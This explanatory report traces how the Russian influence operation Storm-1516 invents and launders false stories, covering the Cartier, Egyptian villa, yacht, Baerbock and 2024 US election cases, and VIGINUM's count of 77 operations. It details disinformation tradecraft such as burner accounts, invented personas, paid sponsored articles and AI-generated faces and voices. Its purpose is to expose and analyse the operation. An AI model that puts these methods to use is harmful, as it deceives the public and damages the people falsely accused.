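# How Russia's Storm-1516 disinformation network launders its fabricated stories

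## What Storm-1516 is and how a false story moves through it

Storm-1516 is a covert Russian influence operation, active since August 2023, that invents news stories and passes them through a series of intermediaries to hide where they came from. Most of the stories falsely accuse Ukrainian leaders, or Western politicians who support Ukraine, of corruption, sexual crimes or electoral fraud. They usually appear as short videos in which a supposed witness, whistle-blower or reporter presents what looks like evidence. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"* (Bernhard and Hock, 2026) reports that Western governments link the operation to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. It also reports that a Moscow think tank paid John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer at the centre of the operation, for his work, as shown by files that hackers took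 from his devices.

The name comes from Microsoft, which gives "Storm" and a number to groups it has not yet fully identified. The label was meant to be temporary, as gnidaproject notes in *Storm-1516 influencer network routinely promotes Russian drones to the Western audience*. Microsoft replaced it with Neva Flood in March 2025, but most investigators and governments kept the old name. Researchers at Clemson University in South Carolina described the campaign in December 2023, before it had a name, and tied at least twelve invented stories to it. Some writers call the whole operation CopyCop, but that name properly belongs to one part of it, the network of fake news sites tied to Dougan, which mostly carry articles rewritten by AI.

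VIGINUM, the French government agency that detects foreign digital interference, classes Storm-1516 as an "information manipulation set", meaning a recurring combination of behaviours, tools, tactics and resources that a hostile actor uses in one or more campaigns. EU DisinfoLab (2026), a research group in Brussels, presents this framework as a way to raise the standard of attribution. Nobody has shown that Storm-1516 is a single office with a staff list. The definition identifies it by how it works, so people and companies can join or leave without making it a different set. This helps investigators because several other Russian influence groups share its websites and helpers.

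In April 2026 Bloomberg published an investigation of the network, which it called the Kremlin's "most powerful covert weapon" in the information war, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks* (2026). Its reporters identified more than 190 fabricated stories since August 2023, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories*. More than 40 per cent of them attacked Ukraine, and about another third concerned elections in other countries. The pace of new stories was still rising in early 2026.

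### A three-step description from 2024

The Ukrainian Week described the method in three steps alongside Bloomberg's findings. First, a supposed whistle-blower or citizen journalist posts a video on a new channel. Next, a network of seemingly independent websites covers it. Russian émigrés, officials and sympathisers then spread it until Western audiences repeat it without knowing its source.

This description is two years older than Bloomberg's investigation. Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (17 April 2024) contains the same steps in nearly the same words, and a diagram that ends in amplification by "expats, Russian officials, and fellow travelers". TechSpot repeated the wording that year. Meduza's point-by-point summary of Bloomberg's findings does not include the three steps. They are therefore best credited to Microsoft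 and read as a description of how the network worked in its first eight months.

Later evidence points to two kinds of outlet in the middle step. Microsoft grouped sites in the Middle East and Africa with English-language ones such as DC Weekly, calling them all "managed or affiliated", but VIGINUM separates them. DC Weekly was a fake newspaper in Dougan's network, while many of the African and Middle Eastern outlets are real news businesses with their own readers, which sold the operators space. The difference matters when tracing a story, because checking whether a newspaper exists won't expose a real one that sold space to the operators.

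### Narrative laundering

Researchers call this narrative laundering, which means passing a false or misleading story through intermediaries to conceal its origin. The term and its three stages follow the standard account of money laundering, in which criminals deposit dirty cash in the financial system, move it through a complex series of transactions and then spend it as if it were legitimate income.

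*Placement* is the first posting of a false story. *Layering* spreads it from there to sources that seem more credible. *Integration* occurs when credible and genuine sources endorse it and real users share it widely. The KGB used this method long before social media in Operation Denver, its 1980s campaign to spread the false claim that the United States had created the AIDS virus.

Three stages are too few for Storm-1516, whose operators put a good deal of effort into making the evidence and into organising its spread. VIGINUM's division is finer, and five terms cover the whole chain:

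| Stage | What happens | Academic stage | French official term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The operators make the false evidence, such as a staged or AI-generated video or a forged document | None; it comes before placement | Described as content, with no stage of its own |
| Seeding | An account or site publishes the material for the first time | Placement | *Primo-diffusion* |
| Layering | Outlets that look independent republish the story, and later posts cite them as the source | Layering | *Blanchiment* |
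| Amplification | Accounts, sites and influencers that work with the operation, or take its money, spread the story | Partly layering, partly integration | *Amplification* |
| Pickup | People and media outside the operation repeat the story, whether or not they know it is false | Integration | *Reprises opportunistes* |

The two models classify fake newspapers differently. The Clemson researchers treated creating one as a new kind of integration, since it delivers the story directly to the target audience through what looks like a respectable newspaper. VIGINUM counts the same sites under seeding or amplification. VIGINUM's classification is better for judging success, because a site the operators control can look like an independent endorsement, but its article is no evidence that the story has persuaded anybody outside the network.

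### The false Baerbock story, July and August 2024

A fabricated story about Annalena Baerbock, then Germany's foreign minister, went through the chain in the usual order. It concerned her supposed private conduct on a visit to Nigeria.

On 29 July 2024, a burner account on YouTube published the video. Operators create or buy these anonymous accounts for one operation and then abandon them. This one, named Adeya, had one video and three subscribers, according to Myth Detector's *Newly-created Media Spread Unsubstantiated Claims to Discredit Annalena Baerbock*. On 30 July, the Daily Post, a Nigerian news site, ran an article that referred to the video. VIGINUM found that from 31 July the amplifiers published posts that drew on the Nigerian article.

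The story then appeared on a German-language site called Zeitgeschenen, among other places. Correctiv (2025), a German investigative newsroom, dates that article to August and notes that the site's name misspells *Zeitgeschehen*, the German word for current events. VIGINUM lists the address among CopyCop's sites. On 3 August, users of X attached a correction to a post that linked to the site. Their note, preserved by the Birdwatch Archive (2024), explained that the magazine with the correctly spelt name had published no such article and that the Daily Post piece was sponsored content. The misspelling was easy to overlook, and even Myth Detector wrote the site's name without the error when debunking the story.

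A reader who tried to check the story on the German site would have found that it cited a newspaper in the country where the events had supposedly happened. The newspaper cited the video, and the trail ended there, at a YouTube channel with no history. Nothing along the way pointed to Russia. Each publication looked more substantial than the source it relied on, but the only evidence was the word of an unknown person in the video.

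### What each stage conceals and what it adds

When they fabricate a story, the operators have someone else make the accusation. VIGINUM estimates that in more than half of the operations it studied, the network recruited people, very probably amateurs, to read a voice-over, play a whistle-blower or act in a staged scene. It chose people to suit the story, such as an Arabic speaker to narrate a false one about Islamic State fighters and a Spanish speaker to narrate one set in Argentina. Since at least February 2024, the network has also used AI tools to create some of the faces and voices. It forges invoices, public registers and press articles as apparent proof.

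The quality of the fabrications is uneven. Many of the performers in the French and English videos have strong East European accents, and one forged newspaper article was dated later than the video it appeared in.

Seeding a story through a burner account hides the operators behind an invented person with a reason to speak out. The account's audience hardly matters at this stage because later publications only need a page to link to, so three subscribers were enough for the Baerbock video. Some of these personas are more developed. For a false story about toxic waste in Ukraine, the operators used a French-speaking "freelance journalist" named Jules Vincent. His X account dated from 2018 and began posting about ecology on 15 November 2023, sometimes in clumsy French. The video came out on YouTube on 27 November with a link to the account. Posting as Vincent, the operators thanked a pro-Russian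 user for sharing the video, continued to write about the environment until early December, and then stopped.

The operators seem to buy some of these accounts ready-made. Three YouTube channels that the network used within ten days of one another in September 2023 were all created on 30 September 2022, and VIGINUM infers that the operators bought them from one supplier. In several cases the operators deleted an account or made it private once they no longer needed it, which makes a story's first appearance the hardest stage to examine later.

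Layering gives later posts a more credible source to cite than a video of an invented witness. The operators write an article that repeats the video's main points and get it into a foreign outlet, usually in Africa or the Middle East. VIGINUM lists 22 outlets that carried such articles, in countries including Nigeria, Senegal, Egypt and Kenya. Storm-1516's operators did not have to find out which newsrooms would take the work, because Project Lakhta had already used at least 17 of their outlets. Project Lakhta was the influence organisation of the late businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, and became famous as the Internet Research Agency or "troll factory".

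In at least seven cases the article carried a label such as "sponsored" or "promoted", and VIGINUM concludes with high confidence that the operators pay for publication. The label is visible on the page itself, but not in a post that says only that a Nigerian newspaper has reported the story. The choice of country also makes the story more believable, since a Nigerian outlet seems well placed to know about events in Nigeria, and an Egyptian one about events in Egypt. Outlets often take the article down after fact-checkers expose it, but by then other sites have already cited it.

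VIGINUM saw layering mainly when the operators had not used a third party to publish the story first. When an influencer or news site publishes a story first, it already has a source other than the operators, so seeding and layering happen in one step. The story also reaches an existing audience on its first day. The operators have increasingly used this method since March 2024.

Amplification conceals the network's coordination by making it look as though many people have each decided that the story deserves attention. VIGINUM distinguishes at least seven methods, and the most common are used together. The CopyCop sites almost always run an article that embeds the video and mentions the foreign outlet, unless they seeded the story themselves. A circle of pro-Russian commentators repeats the story in several languages, and X accounts with larger followings, some of them probably paid by the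 operators, spread it further. Operators have also posed as the whistle-blower to answer questions from the public, and have planted comments under articles on American and British news sites. Lawfare observes that people tend to follow influencers to whom they feel some connection, and so want to believe what they hear from them.

In the pickup stage, the people who repeat the story often do not know where it began, so they may have nothing to hide. Ordinary users and Western politicians have spread these stories. Russian embassies and state media also repeat them, and by then they can cite foreign sources. A well-known person who repeats a story in good faith gives it credibility that the operators could not create themselves.

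The boundary between amplification and pickup is the weakest part of the scheme because it depends on whom the operators paid or instructed, which outsiders seldom see. VIGINUM relies on timing and regularity. When the same commentators repeat almost every story within hours of its first appearance, it judges that someone has asked them to. It regards most of the Russian state outlets and pro-Russian Western accounts further down the chain as opportunists, but allows that some may act on request. A count of "organic" repetition would therefore be uncertain too.

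### VIGINUM's 77 operations

The fullest public count comes from a report that VIGINUM published on 6 May 2025, the same day as the French Foreign Ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025). The report covers 77 operations between August 2023 and 5 March 2025, about one a week. Each operation is a false story and its distribution, however many posts that involved.

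Thirty-five of the 77 operations aimed to damage Ukraine, its leaders or those close to them. The most common theme, in 14 operations, was the false claim that President Volodymyr Zelensky and his circle had spent large sums on luxuries and property, usually with Western aid money. The other 42 operations targeted Western politicians and governments, elections and Russian opposition figures in exile. At least 20 operations dealt with elections, including at least 12 that dealt with the 2024 American presidential election.

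Burner accounts seeded 45 of the 77 stories. At least 18 first appeared on CopyCop sites or their social media accounts, and at least seven through pro-Russian media and influencers. These figures total less than 77 because two are minimums and some stories started elsewhere, such as in a Kenyan news outlet. Burner accounts launched all of the first 17 operations but only 28 of the next 60, so the method Microsoft described, in which a whistle-blower appears on a new channel, was at first standard and later one of several. VIGINUM could confirm layering in at least half of the 77 operations.

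VIGINUM's published list of Storm-1516 operations gives each one a title, a date and in most cases a link to the first publication, but not the reasons for including it. The rest of the report shows what kinds of evidence the analysts had. They looked at the type of video and who spread it, and repeatedly found the same foreign outlets and commentators. For websites, they had technical evidence, such as server addresses and registration habits shared with known CopyCop sites. They also drew on connections found in earlier work by journalists, fact-checkers and academics.

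Together, this is good evidence that the stories are connected, since unconnected hoaxers would be unlikely to happen on the same Nigerian advertorials and the same dozen commentators. But because analysts use this chain to recognise the network's operations, the operations they recognise will tend to show it. The figure for layering describes stories that already looked like Storm-1516. If the same people released a story by an unfamiliar route, it might well be missing from the list.

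Failed stories are probably missing too, because a video that nobody shared and no fact-checker noticed is hard to find, especially if its makers delete the account. The 77 cases are likely to include most of the successes but an unknown fraction of the failures, so their average reach would overstate the network's. VIGINUM's mission may also skew the sample, since the agency exists to protect French public debate and has most reason to look at stories that involve France and its neighbours.

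VIGINUM's sample also closes too early to show some later changes in targets. Armenia does not appear in any of the 77 titles, yet DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examines 45 campaigns against that country since the spring of 2025. France and Germany have also moved up the list of targets, with 30 false claims in Huet, Wolf and Maitland's *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine's European Allies Funding its Defense* (2026). Ukraine's share seems to have held up: it was 45 per cent in VIGINUM's sample and more than 40 per cent in Bloomberg's count, which runs a year longer.

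## Three stories of 2023: Cartier jewellery, a villa in Egypt and two yachts

*Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023), in which two Clemson researchers first described the campaign, uses a story about a shop receipt as its example. The story falsely accused Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, of spending $1.1 million at Cartier in New York while she was there for her husband's speech to the United Nations.

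### The Cartier receipt

On 30 September 2023, a YouTube account named Marshall Leonard published a video in which a woman said she had served Zelenska while working as an intern at Cartier. In her invented story, Zelenska lost her temper and had her dismissed, and the intern took a copy of the receipt as she left. The video shows the receipt just long enough for a viewer to capture a clear image. The YouTube account dated from 2020 but had no other videos. The video had supposedly come from the intern's Instagram page, which was private by the time the story spread, so nobody could look through her earlier posts.

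NetAfrique, a French-language news site in Burkina Faso, ran the story on 2 October. Within hours, at least four more African sites published versions of it. The Nation, a Nigerian newspaper, ran the first one in English. Every version linked to the video and offered no other evidence. DC Weekly, the fake Washington newspaper in Dougan's network, followed on 3 October.

An account called Woke Martin was the first to post about it on X, the same day. The account had posted nothing before that week, and all 306 of its followers were empty profiles. It mentioned The Nation's article nearly a dozen times in replies to right-leaning influencers. One of them, who posts as Lord Bebo, shared the story the next day in a thread that drew nearly 750,000 views. Linvill and Warren suggest that the replies led Lord Bebo to the story, although the order of events doesn't prove it.

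On 4 October, a post by an X account called Megatron passed a million views. It gave its source as "The Nation", which some readers may well have taken for the American magazine of the same name. That day and the next, more than three dozen Russian outlets ran the story, including the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the television channel REN TV and RT. All of them cited the Nigerian article as the original, so Russian audiences received the story as foreign news. The Russian embassy in London also posted a link to the article.

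Newsweek published a fact-check on 5 October. Two days later the Italian news site Open identified the woman in the video as a student and salon manager in St Petersburg who had never worked for Cartier and did not live in New York. VIGINUM thinks the operators probably recruited her in Russia. Most fact-checks establish only that a claim is false, but Open's also linked the video to a city. Prigozhin's troll factory was based in St Petersburg, but several million people live there, so we can't tell from the woman's address who hired her.

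Linvill and Warren reconstructed the rest of the chain from public traces. They archived the articles, noted which source each one cited, and compared the dates with a chart of that week's posts on X. Many real users began sharing the story on 4 October, after the African articles and Woke Martin's replies. Linvill and Warren then checked the articles DC Weekly had featured between August and November and in early December, and found eleven more stories with the same history. Each had begun as a video or recording from a supposed witness or insider, passed through African, Arabic or pro-Russian sites, and reached DC Weekly at about the same time, so they attribute all twelve to one network. They think one actor probably arranged some or many of the articles in the Russian coverage, but they do not show it.

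They also estimated how many English-language posts each story had produced. They used keyword searches on Sprinklr, a commercial tool that collects posts from X, Reddit, VK, YouTube and parts of Instagram and Facebook, and they call the results extremely conservative minimums. The Cartier story passed 20,000 posts. Only two others had more, at over 40,000 each, and one of those was the yacht story. Together, these three account for almost nine-tenths of the total. Six of the twelve stories had minimums below 1,000, and one had only 25. This is partly because the latest stories had been out for only days when the report appeared, but some of those with the fewest posts dated from September and October. The Cartier story is therefore a good example of the method, but most of the stories spread much less.

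### The villa and the journalist who never existed

The first operation on VIGINUM's list came six weeks before the Cartier story. On 20 August 2023, a man presenting himself as Mohamed al-Alawi, an Egyptian investigative journalist, posted two videos on a new YouTube account. He falsely claimed that Zelensky's mother-in-law had bought a villa in the Red Sea resort of El Gouna for $4.85 million. In one video he held up what he said was the contract, but viewers could not read it.

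An incomplete copy appeared two days later in The Punch, a Nigerian daily, according to The New Arab's *Pro-Russia disinfo behind claim 'Ukraine killed Egyptian journalist'* (2024). The article carried the byline Arthur Nkono and quoted a political scientist, Abdulrahman Alabbassy, on the corruption the purchase supposedly revealed. Steven Lee Myers, who covers disinformation for The New York Times, looked for both men and said in On the Media's *Russia's Network of Ghost Journalists* that neither appeared anywhere except in accounts of this story. The operators had invented a reporter in Egypt, and the author and expert in the article confirming his scoop seem to have been invented too.

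The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, traced the story to other platforms in *Fake investigative journalists, Kremlin’s latest effort to discredit President Zelenskyy* (2024). It found that Sonja van den Ende, a Dutch activist whose articles had appeared in Russian propaganda outlets, posted the story on X a day after The Punch's article. Versions in French and Romanian followed. Eight days after the original video, Russia's Channel One, Rossiya 24 and RT's Arabic and German services presented the story as the work of a renowned Egyptian journalist, according to The Irish Times' *Fake news with plot twists* (2024). An analyst at the security company Blackbird.AI judged that nearly 29 per cent of the accounts amplifying the reports were probably bots, a share she considered unusually high.

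The company that owns the resort quickly denied the story, saying on 31 August that the villa belonged to an Egyptian family. Naguib Sawiris, a member of the family behind the development, denied the sale on X. A Ukrainian government centre that counters disinformation did the same on 1 September, and the story then stalled.

The villa story returned in December with a claim that al-Alawi had been murdered. Somebody created a YouTube channel called Akhbar Masr ("News of Egypt") on 20 December and posted two videos the next day. One showed a dimly lit street corner where al-Alawi had supposedly died. In the other, which lasts 76 seconds, a man who hid his face and claimed to be al-Alawi's brother Ahmad said the police believed that Ukrainian special forces had beaten al-Alawi to death on the orders of Zelensky or another senior official. All of this was false. The interviewer appeared only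 as what looked like an AI-generated avatar, and The New Arab's investigators thought the voice sounded very much like al-Alawi's.

The Punch ran the murder story on 22 December, and Clear Story News, another site linked to Dougan, published it the next day. El-Mostaqbal, an Egyptian online news outlet, published an article with both videos. The English edition of Pravda.ru, a pro-Kremlin site, relied on that article, and other outlets then relied on Pravda.ru, including the London-based Arabi21 and al-Araby al-Jadeed, The New Arab's sister publication. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that Infobrics.org, run by a Russian agency that the US Treasury had sanctioned in 2021, called al-Alawi "reputable". As people repeated the claim, they dropped details that had made it look doubtful. Myers noticed that posts which began with "mysterious circumstances" ended by stating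 flatly that Ukrainians had killed al-Alawi.

On 30 December, Egypt's interior ministry denied the story in a post on X. It had no report or evidence of harm to anyone resembling the man in the video. According to the news site Egypt Telegraph, the Egyptian journalists' union spent three days looking for al-Alawi and his work and concluded that it had no member of that name.

### How the sequel uses the first fake

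The murder story gives people a reason to believe the villa story, which had lacked one. Killing a reporter over an invention would make little sense, so anyone who accepts that Ukraine killed al-Alawi for his scoop will tend to accept the scoop as well. Pravda.ru and the others also had to explain why he had died, so each report of the murder repeated the villa claim. The claim had been in dispute in August, but the December reports treated it as background, so people who had missed the denials first saw it presented as an established fact.

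The sequel also explains gaps in the first story. Al-Alawi's reported death accounts for why he had posted nothing since August, and "Ahmad" said there were no earlier articles because this had been his brother's first big assignment. The death could also make the owner's denial look like part of a cover-up. But the second fake adds no independent evidence to the first. The villa story still depends on al-Alawi's word, and the claim that he existed depends on a man who covered his face with his hand and appeared on a channel that was one day old.

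The claims also became harder to check. In August, the company that owned the resort could settle the question by saying whose villa it was. In December, somebody had to show that the man reported dead had never existed, and it took a government ministry and a professional body to do so convincingly. A researcher told Myers that the network had never brought a character back before, and the idea may have been an experiment. It revived a story that had been inactive for almost four months.

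### What the 35 per cent figure measures

ISD found that posts about the killing had a million views on X on 25 December alone. VIGINUM reports that the murder story appeared in 35 per cent of X posts containing the keyword "Zelensky" in the 48 hours after it was first published. Its source is *Writers of the Storm* (Warren, Linvill and colleagues, 2024), a Clemson study of who makes the network's stories and how they go viral.

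The figure is the percentage of posts with the keyword during the period that included the story. This is a sensible way to judge the story's prominence, because it compares the story with everything else people were saying about the president. On that measure, the invented crime made up about a third of the conversation about him.

Several things could change the percentage without changing how many people the story reached. A literal search for "Zelensky" would miss posts in Cyrillic or Arabic script and posts that use "Zelenskyy", the Ukrainian government's preferred English spelling. People who choose different spellings may also differ in their politics. The figure counts posts rather than people, so an account like Woke Martin, which repeated itself a dozen times in a day, would be counted a dozen times. The percentage can also rise because there are fewer posts in the rest of the conversation,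 which is likely at Christmas.

The start of the 48 hours is also unclear. The videos went up on 21 December, but the million views ISD reported came on the 25th, and The New Arab dates the wider spread in the media to the 26th. If the 48 hours began when the videos went up on YouTube, they ended before the busiest day. The researchers more probably began counting when the story took off on X, in which case the 35 per cent would describe its peak. Either way, the figure measures how far the story dominated discussion, not how many people believed it, since a post mocking the story would count as much as one accepting it.

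### The trade in sponsored articles

The Punch published both halves of the al-Alawi story, and both times it was selling the space. Its August article was sponsored content, Myers found, and the one in December stood under the heading "Branded Content". The newspaper later took both down and did not answer when Myers asked how the first had come about. The evidence of payment varies from outlet to outlet:

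| Outlet | Country | False story | Evidence of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Punch | Nigeria | Villa, 22 August 2023 | Sponsored content with an apparently invented byline; later deleted |
| NetAfrique | Burkina Faso | Cartier, 2 October 2023 | No label reported, but Project Lakhta had used the site earlier |
| The Nation | Nigeria | Cartier, 2 October 2023 | Listed alongside sponsored content |
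| The Punch | Nigeria | Murder, 22 December 2023 | "Branded Content" label; later deleted |
| El-Mostaqbal | Egypt | Murder, December 2023 | VIGINUM thinks payment probable; Project Lakhta had used the site earlier; later deleted |

Some of the articles that VIGINUM counts as labelled were only placed in a section of the site reserved for paid material. An outlet may not know who the real customer is. The South African, which ran a false story about Germany a year later, acknowledged that an intermediary had paid it. When a broker offers an article and a fee, the outlet's sales staff have little reason to ask where the text came from.

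Some outlets had plenty of chances to become suspicious. The Nation carried seven of the twelve stories in Linvill and Warren's list, from the Cartier article on 2 October to a fake recording of Zelensky on 6 December. Newsweek and Open exposed the first within a week, but The Nation published six more. Senenews, in Senegal, carried four. This repetition suggests that editors either weren't reading the paid articles or didn't mind publishing them.

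The Cartier story shows how useful a real newspaper's name was to the operators. Three dozen Russian outlets could cite a Nigerian newspaper instead of their only other source, a YouTube account with 35 subscribers.

Deleting an article after fact-checkers have exposed it protects the outlet more than the public. By the time El-Mostaqbal removed its report of the murder, Pravda.ru had used it. Anyone who followed the link afterwards would have found an empty page, and might have concluded that the Ukrainians had silenced the Egyptian editors too. Deleting a sponsored article also removes the label, the clearest sign that someone had paid for it. Investigators can still read several of these articles only because someone archived them in time.

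Because so many of the outlets had already worked for Project Lakhta, VIGINUM suspects that former Lakhta staff passed on their working methods. Lakhta had also hired amateur actors and planted comments under Western news articles, and Storm-1516 does both in much the same way. These similarities strengthen VIGINUM's case. Shared outlets alone would be weak evidence, because a website that sells space will sell it to anyone, and two Russian groups could easily find the same seller.

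### The two yachts

The operators' next invented journalist, Shahzad Nasir, appeared in November 2023. His profile on X described him as a reporter for Emirates 24/7, an English-language news outlet in Dubai. In a YouTube video, he presented forged documents to support the false claim that Zelensky had bought the yachts Lucky Me and My Legacy for $75 million through two associates, the brothers Boris and Serhiy Shefir.

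This time the first article that Linvill and Warren found appeared on The Islander on 21 November, rather than in a newspaper that sold space. VIGINUM links the site to Chay Bowes, an Irish journalist who used to work for RT and lives in Russia. Senenews followed on the 23rd and DC Weekly on the 24th. On 27 November a post on X that credited The Islander drew 4.2 million views, and Clayton Morris, co-host of the American podcast Redacted, told his audience that their taxes had paid for the yachts.

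The forgers used an old form. Swann (2024) explains in *Did Volodymyr Zelenskyy use US aid to buy yachts?* that in each document they claimed the Mediterranean Yacht Brokers Association's approval for a sale in October 2023. That organisation had changed its name in 2008 and now has a different logo. Anyone can download a blank version of its 2005 sale agreement for free.

The yachts were real, but Burgess, which was selling My Legacy, told the Associated Press that the yacht had not been sold, in a statement that iNFOnews carried. BehneMar, the broker for Lucky Me, called the claim "totally wrong and false". Both yachts were still on the market on 21 February 2024, four months after the supposed purchases, with a combined asking price of about $68 million. Using real yachts gave the story names and photographs that people could look up, but it also meant that two companies had records to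 disprove it.

The choice of buyers was cleverer, because the Shefirs really were Zelensky's friends and former business partners, and their financial dealings with him had already been in the news. The Pandora Papers, a leak of offshore company records that journalists published in 2021, showed that a month before his election Zelensky had transferred his shares in an offshore company to Serhiy Shefir, who later joined his administration. ICIJ, the journalists' consortium that led the investigation, has pointed out that Russian disinformation campaigns borrowed from its work more than once. Anyone who searched for the brothers' names would have found genuine articles about them, Zelensky and offshore companies. Those articles had nothing to do with yachts, but they would have made the forgery look like a new development in a true story.

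### What Vance and Greene said

Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican member of the House of Representatives, shared the story in November 2023. According to The New Arab, she again accused Zelensky and his government of corruption, and she linked to a website that covered the yacht rumour. JD Vance, then a senator and now vice-president, mentioned yachts in December on *War Room*, the podcast of Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. In a passage that On the Media replayed, Vance complained that the war would easily put the United States half a trillion dollars "in the hole", and asked why: "So that one of Zelenskyy's ministers can buy a bigger yacht?"

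Later accounts of Vance's remarks are more specific than the recording. Meduza, summarising Bloomberg, reports that he repeated the claim about the two yachts to explain his opposition to further support for Ukraine. The historian Timothy Snyder told a House committee in written testimony that Vance had used the yacht example as "his justification for opposing aid", and stated just as definitely that Greene "spread the fiction" (Snyder, 2024). But in the passage that On the Media broadcast, Vance did not mention two yachts, the Shefirs or $75 million. He spoke of a minister, which neither brother was, and of a yacht that somebody might buy in future. He was very likely alluding to the false story, which was a few weeks old and all over social media, but he did not assert that a particular sale had taken place. The yacht also came second to a complaint about the total cost of the war, which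 he could have made without it.

In February 2024, Thom Tillis, a Republican senator who supported the aid bill, complained on the Senate floor that its opponents had "heard somebody say" that oligarchs would use the money to buy yachts. On the Media presents this as a rebuke to Vance, who had alluded to the story. Tillis's speech is the most concrete documented effect of the story on Congress.

The BBC went further in December 2023, when it headlined an investigation "How pro-Russian 'yacht' propaganda influenced US debate over Ukraine aid". VIGINUM cites that investigation when it states that members of Congress repeated the network's stories, sometimes as a reason to cut or suspend aid. The headline is right if "influenced" means that politicians brought up the yachts in the debate, but other evidence would be needed to show that the story changed anyone's position or delayed the money.

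Greene's record suggests that the story did not change her position. She had told a meeting in her district in May 2023, six months before Nasir's video, that Zelensky and his government were corrupt. The story gave her a new example of a claim she was already making. The Senate passed the aid bill in February 2024, with about $60 billion for Ukraine, but it then stalled in the House. Some Democrats wanted to separate Ukraine's money from Israel's, some Republicans wanted to make Ukraine's money a loan, and the Speaker was in no hurry to hold a vote. Congress approved the aid that April. The false story about yachts may have made it easier for some members to hold out, but the order of events can't show whether it did, because they already had several public reasons to do so.

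Two senior Republicans believed that Russian propaganda was affecting their party. VOA (2024) reported that Mike Turner, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, said colleagues had repeated some of it on the House floor, and that Michael McCaul of the Foreign Affairs Committee said it had "infected a good chunk" of Republican voters. Both were speaking about Russian messages in general, and neither singled out the yacht story.

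Myers told On the Media that influence is hard to measure, and that a story like this can succeed by entering the public conversation, without tipping an election or a Senate vote. That may be what the operators want, but it is too easy a test of effect, since one remark by one senator is enough to pass it. Myers also took his interviewer's question about corruption in Ukraine as a sign that the Russian narrative had succeeded. But Ukrainians were worried about corruption independently of Storm-1516. In surveys published in September 2023, before the yacht story appeared, 78 per cent of them held their president directly responsible for corruption in government. Americans who were worried about corruption in Ukraine could have learned of it from ordinary news reports.

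It may be better to measure the combined effect of the stories than the effect of any one. The operators kept inventing purchases for Zelensky, and by 2026 the list in EDMO's *From Zelensky to Magyar* included a couple more yachts, a ranch in Wyoming and a stolen Cézanne. EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, thinks that so many stories can leave many people with a lasting distrust of him. It also observes that the purchases look ridiculous when listed together, but most people come across them one at a time.

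## The 2024 US election: deepfaked witnesses and paid influencers

In 2023 the operators had to wait for well-known accounts to notice their stories. Four days passed between the Cartier video and the post about it that reached a million views, and in the meantime Woke Martin kept mentioning the story to influencers. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, the operators cut that delay to hours. By the end of October, people with large followings were the first to publish some of the videos.

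VIGINUM counts at least twelve operations against this election, running from April to November. The first falsely claimed that the CIA ran a troll farm in Kyiv to make sure Donald Trump lost. From August, most of the stories attacked Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, and her running mate, Tim Walz, or invented violence and fraud at the polls. VIGINUM lists eleven stories about the candidates or the vote between 30 August and election day, 5 November. That is about one every six days, slightly faster than the network's average across all subjects.

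### A television station that did not exist

On 2 September, a website posing as a San Francisco television station called KBSF-TV falsely reported that Harris had been involved in a hit-and-run in 2011. In the accompanying video, a woman said the accident had left her paralysed. No such station exists, and the site's makers had registered its address in Iceland, according to West Hawaii Today's *US intelligence says Russians created fake California news site*. The Record's *Russia targets Harris campaign with wave of fake videos* reports that they had set up the site only days earlier. Microsoft identified the woman as an actor, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian influence network creates fake content to smear Harris campaign*.

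For the Cartier story, the operators had needed a burner account to post the video and African news sites to report it. This time, KBSF-TV both posted the video and reported the story. A local station is a natural source for a story about an old road accident. VIGINUM attributes the site with high confidence to Dougan's CopyCop network, so the operators did not have to find an outlet that would sell them space. But a real broadcaster leaves traces outside its own website, so anyone who searched for the station elsewhere could have exposed it as fake.

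A site a few days old has no regular readers, so other people had to spread the story. Right-leaning social media users did, and their posts drew millions of views. Russian efforts had attracted little attention for months, but Fortune (2024) reported that Americans were now sharing some of the new fakes in outrage, without knowing where they came from. Clint Watts, who runs Microsoft's threat analysis centre, thought people were getting more heated as the election approached and were taking in information from sources they would not know how to evaluate.

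### The stolen identity

Shortly after noon on 16 October, an X account published a four-minute video in which a man falsely accused Walz of abusing him at a Minnesota high school in 1997. The man gave the name of a real former pupil who had been at the school while Walz taught there. The Washington Post (2024) found the former pupil in Hawaii. He showed its reporters his driving licence and said he had never met Walz and was not the man in the video.

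The impostor correctly gave facts a stranger could look up, such as the former pupil's name and school. But he also described troubles in the pupil's family and private life that year, and the real former pupil told the Post that the opposite was true. This suggests that whoever wrote the script worked from public material. The former pupil suspected that they had used his dormant social media accounts.

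The operators had invented the Egyptian journalist al-Alawi, but this time they stole a real person's identity, so people who searched for the accuser's name would find that he existed and had gone to the right school. The drawback is that a real person can object. Without waiting for him to object, some X users looked him up in school yearbooks and saw that the faces did not match.

The account that posted the video was created in October 2023 and had mostly shared content about dogs. The video got little attention for several hours, until an anonymous account associated with the QAnon conspiracy theory repackaged it. That post drew more than 5.4 million views in 22 hours before its owner deleted it. Accounts linked to the same owner or owners put the video on Rumble, Truth Social and Gettr, three platforms popular with Trump's supporters. VIGINUM found that CopyCop also spread the story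 on more than a hundred of its domains, but most of the measured audience came from the anonymous account's post on X.

Nobody has shown that the operators paid for that post. Check Your Fact's *FACT CHECK* (2024) preserves another post from the same day by @TheWakeninq, an account that VIGINUM thinks the operators probably paid. Eight days later, the account went from amplifying the network's fabrications to being the first to publish one, a staged video of somebody tearing up Trump ballots in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. Somebody must have supplied the video, which suggests contact with the operators or an intermediary, though the supplier could have sent it as an anonymous tip without paying.

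The Walz video also joined a rumour that was already spreading. CBS News' *Russian disinformation groups promoting false claims about Gov. Tim Walz, experts say* separates four sets of accusations that month:

- On 5 October, Dougan interviewed an anonymous man on Rumble who claimed that Walz had abused him when he was an exchange student from Kazakhstan. The exchange programme had no record of any student from Kazakhstan in the area's schools between 2000 and 2020.
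- On 12 October, an X user made insinuations about Walz's school trips to China, without evidence.
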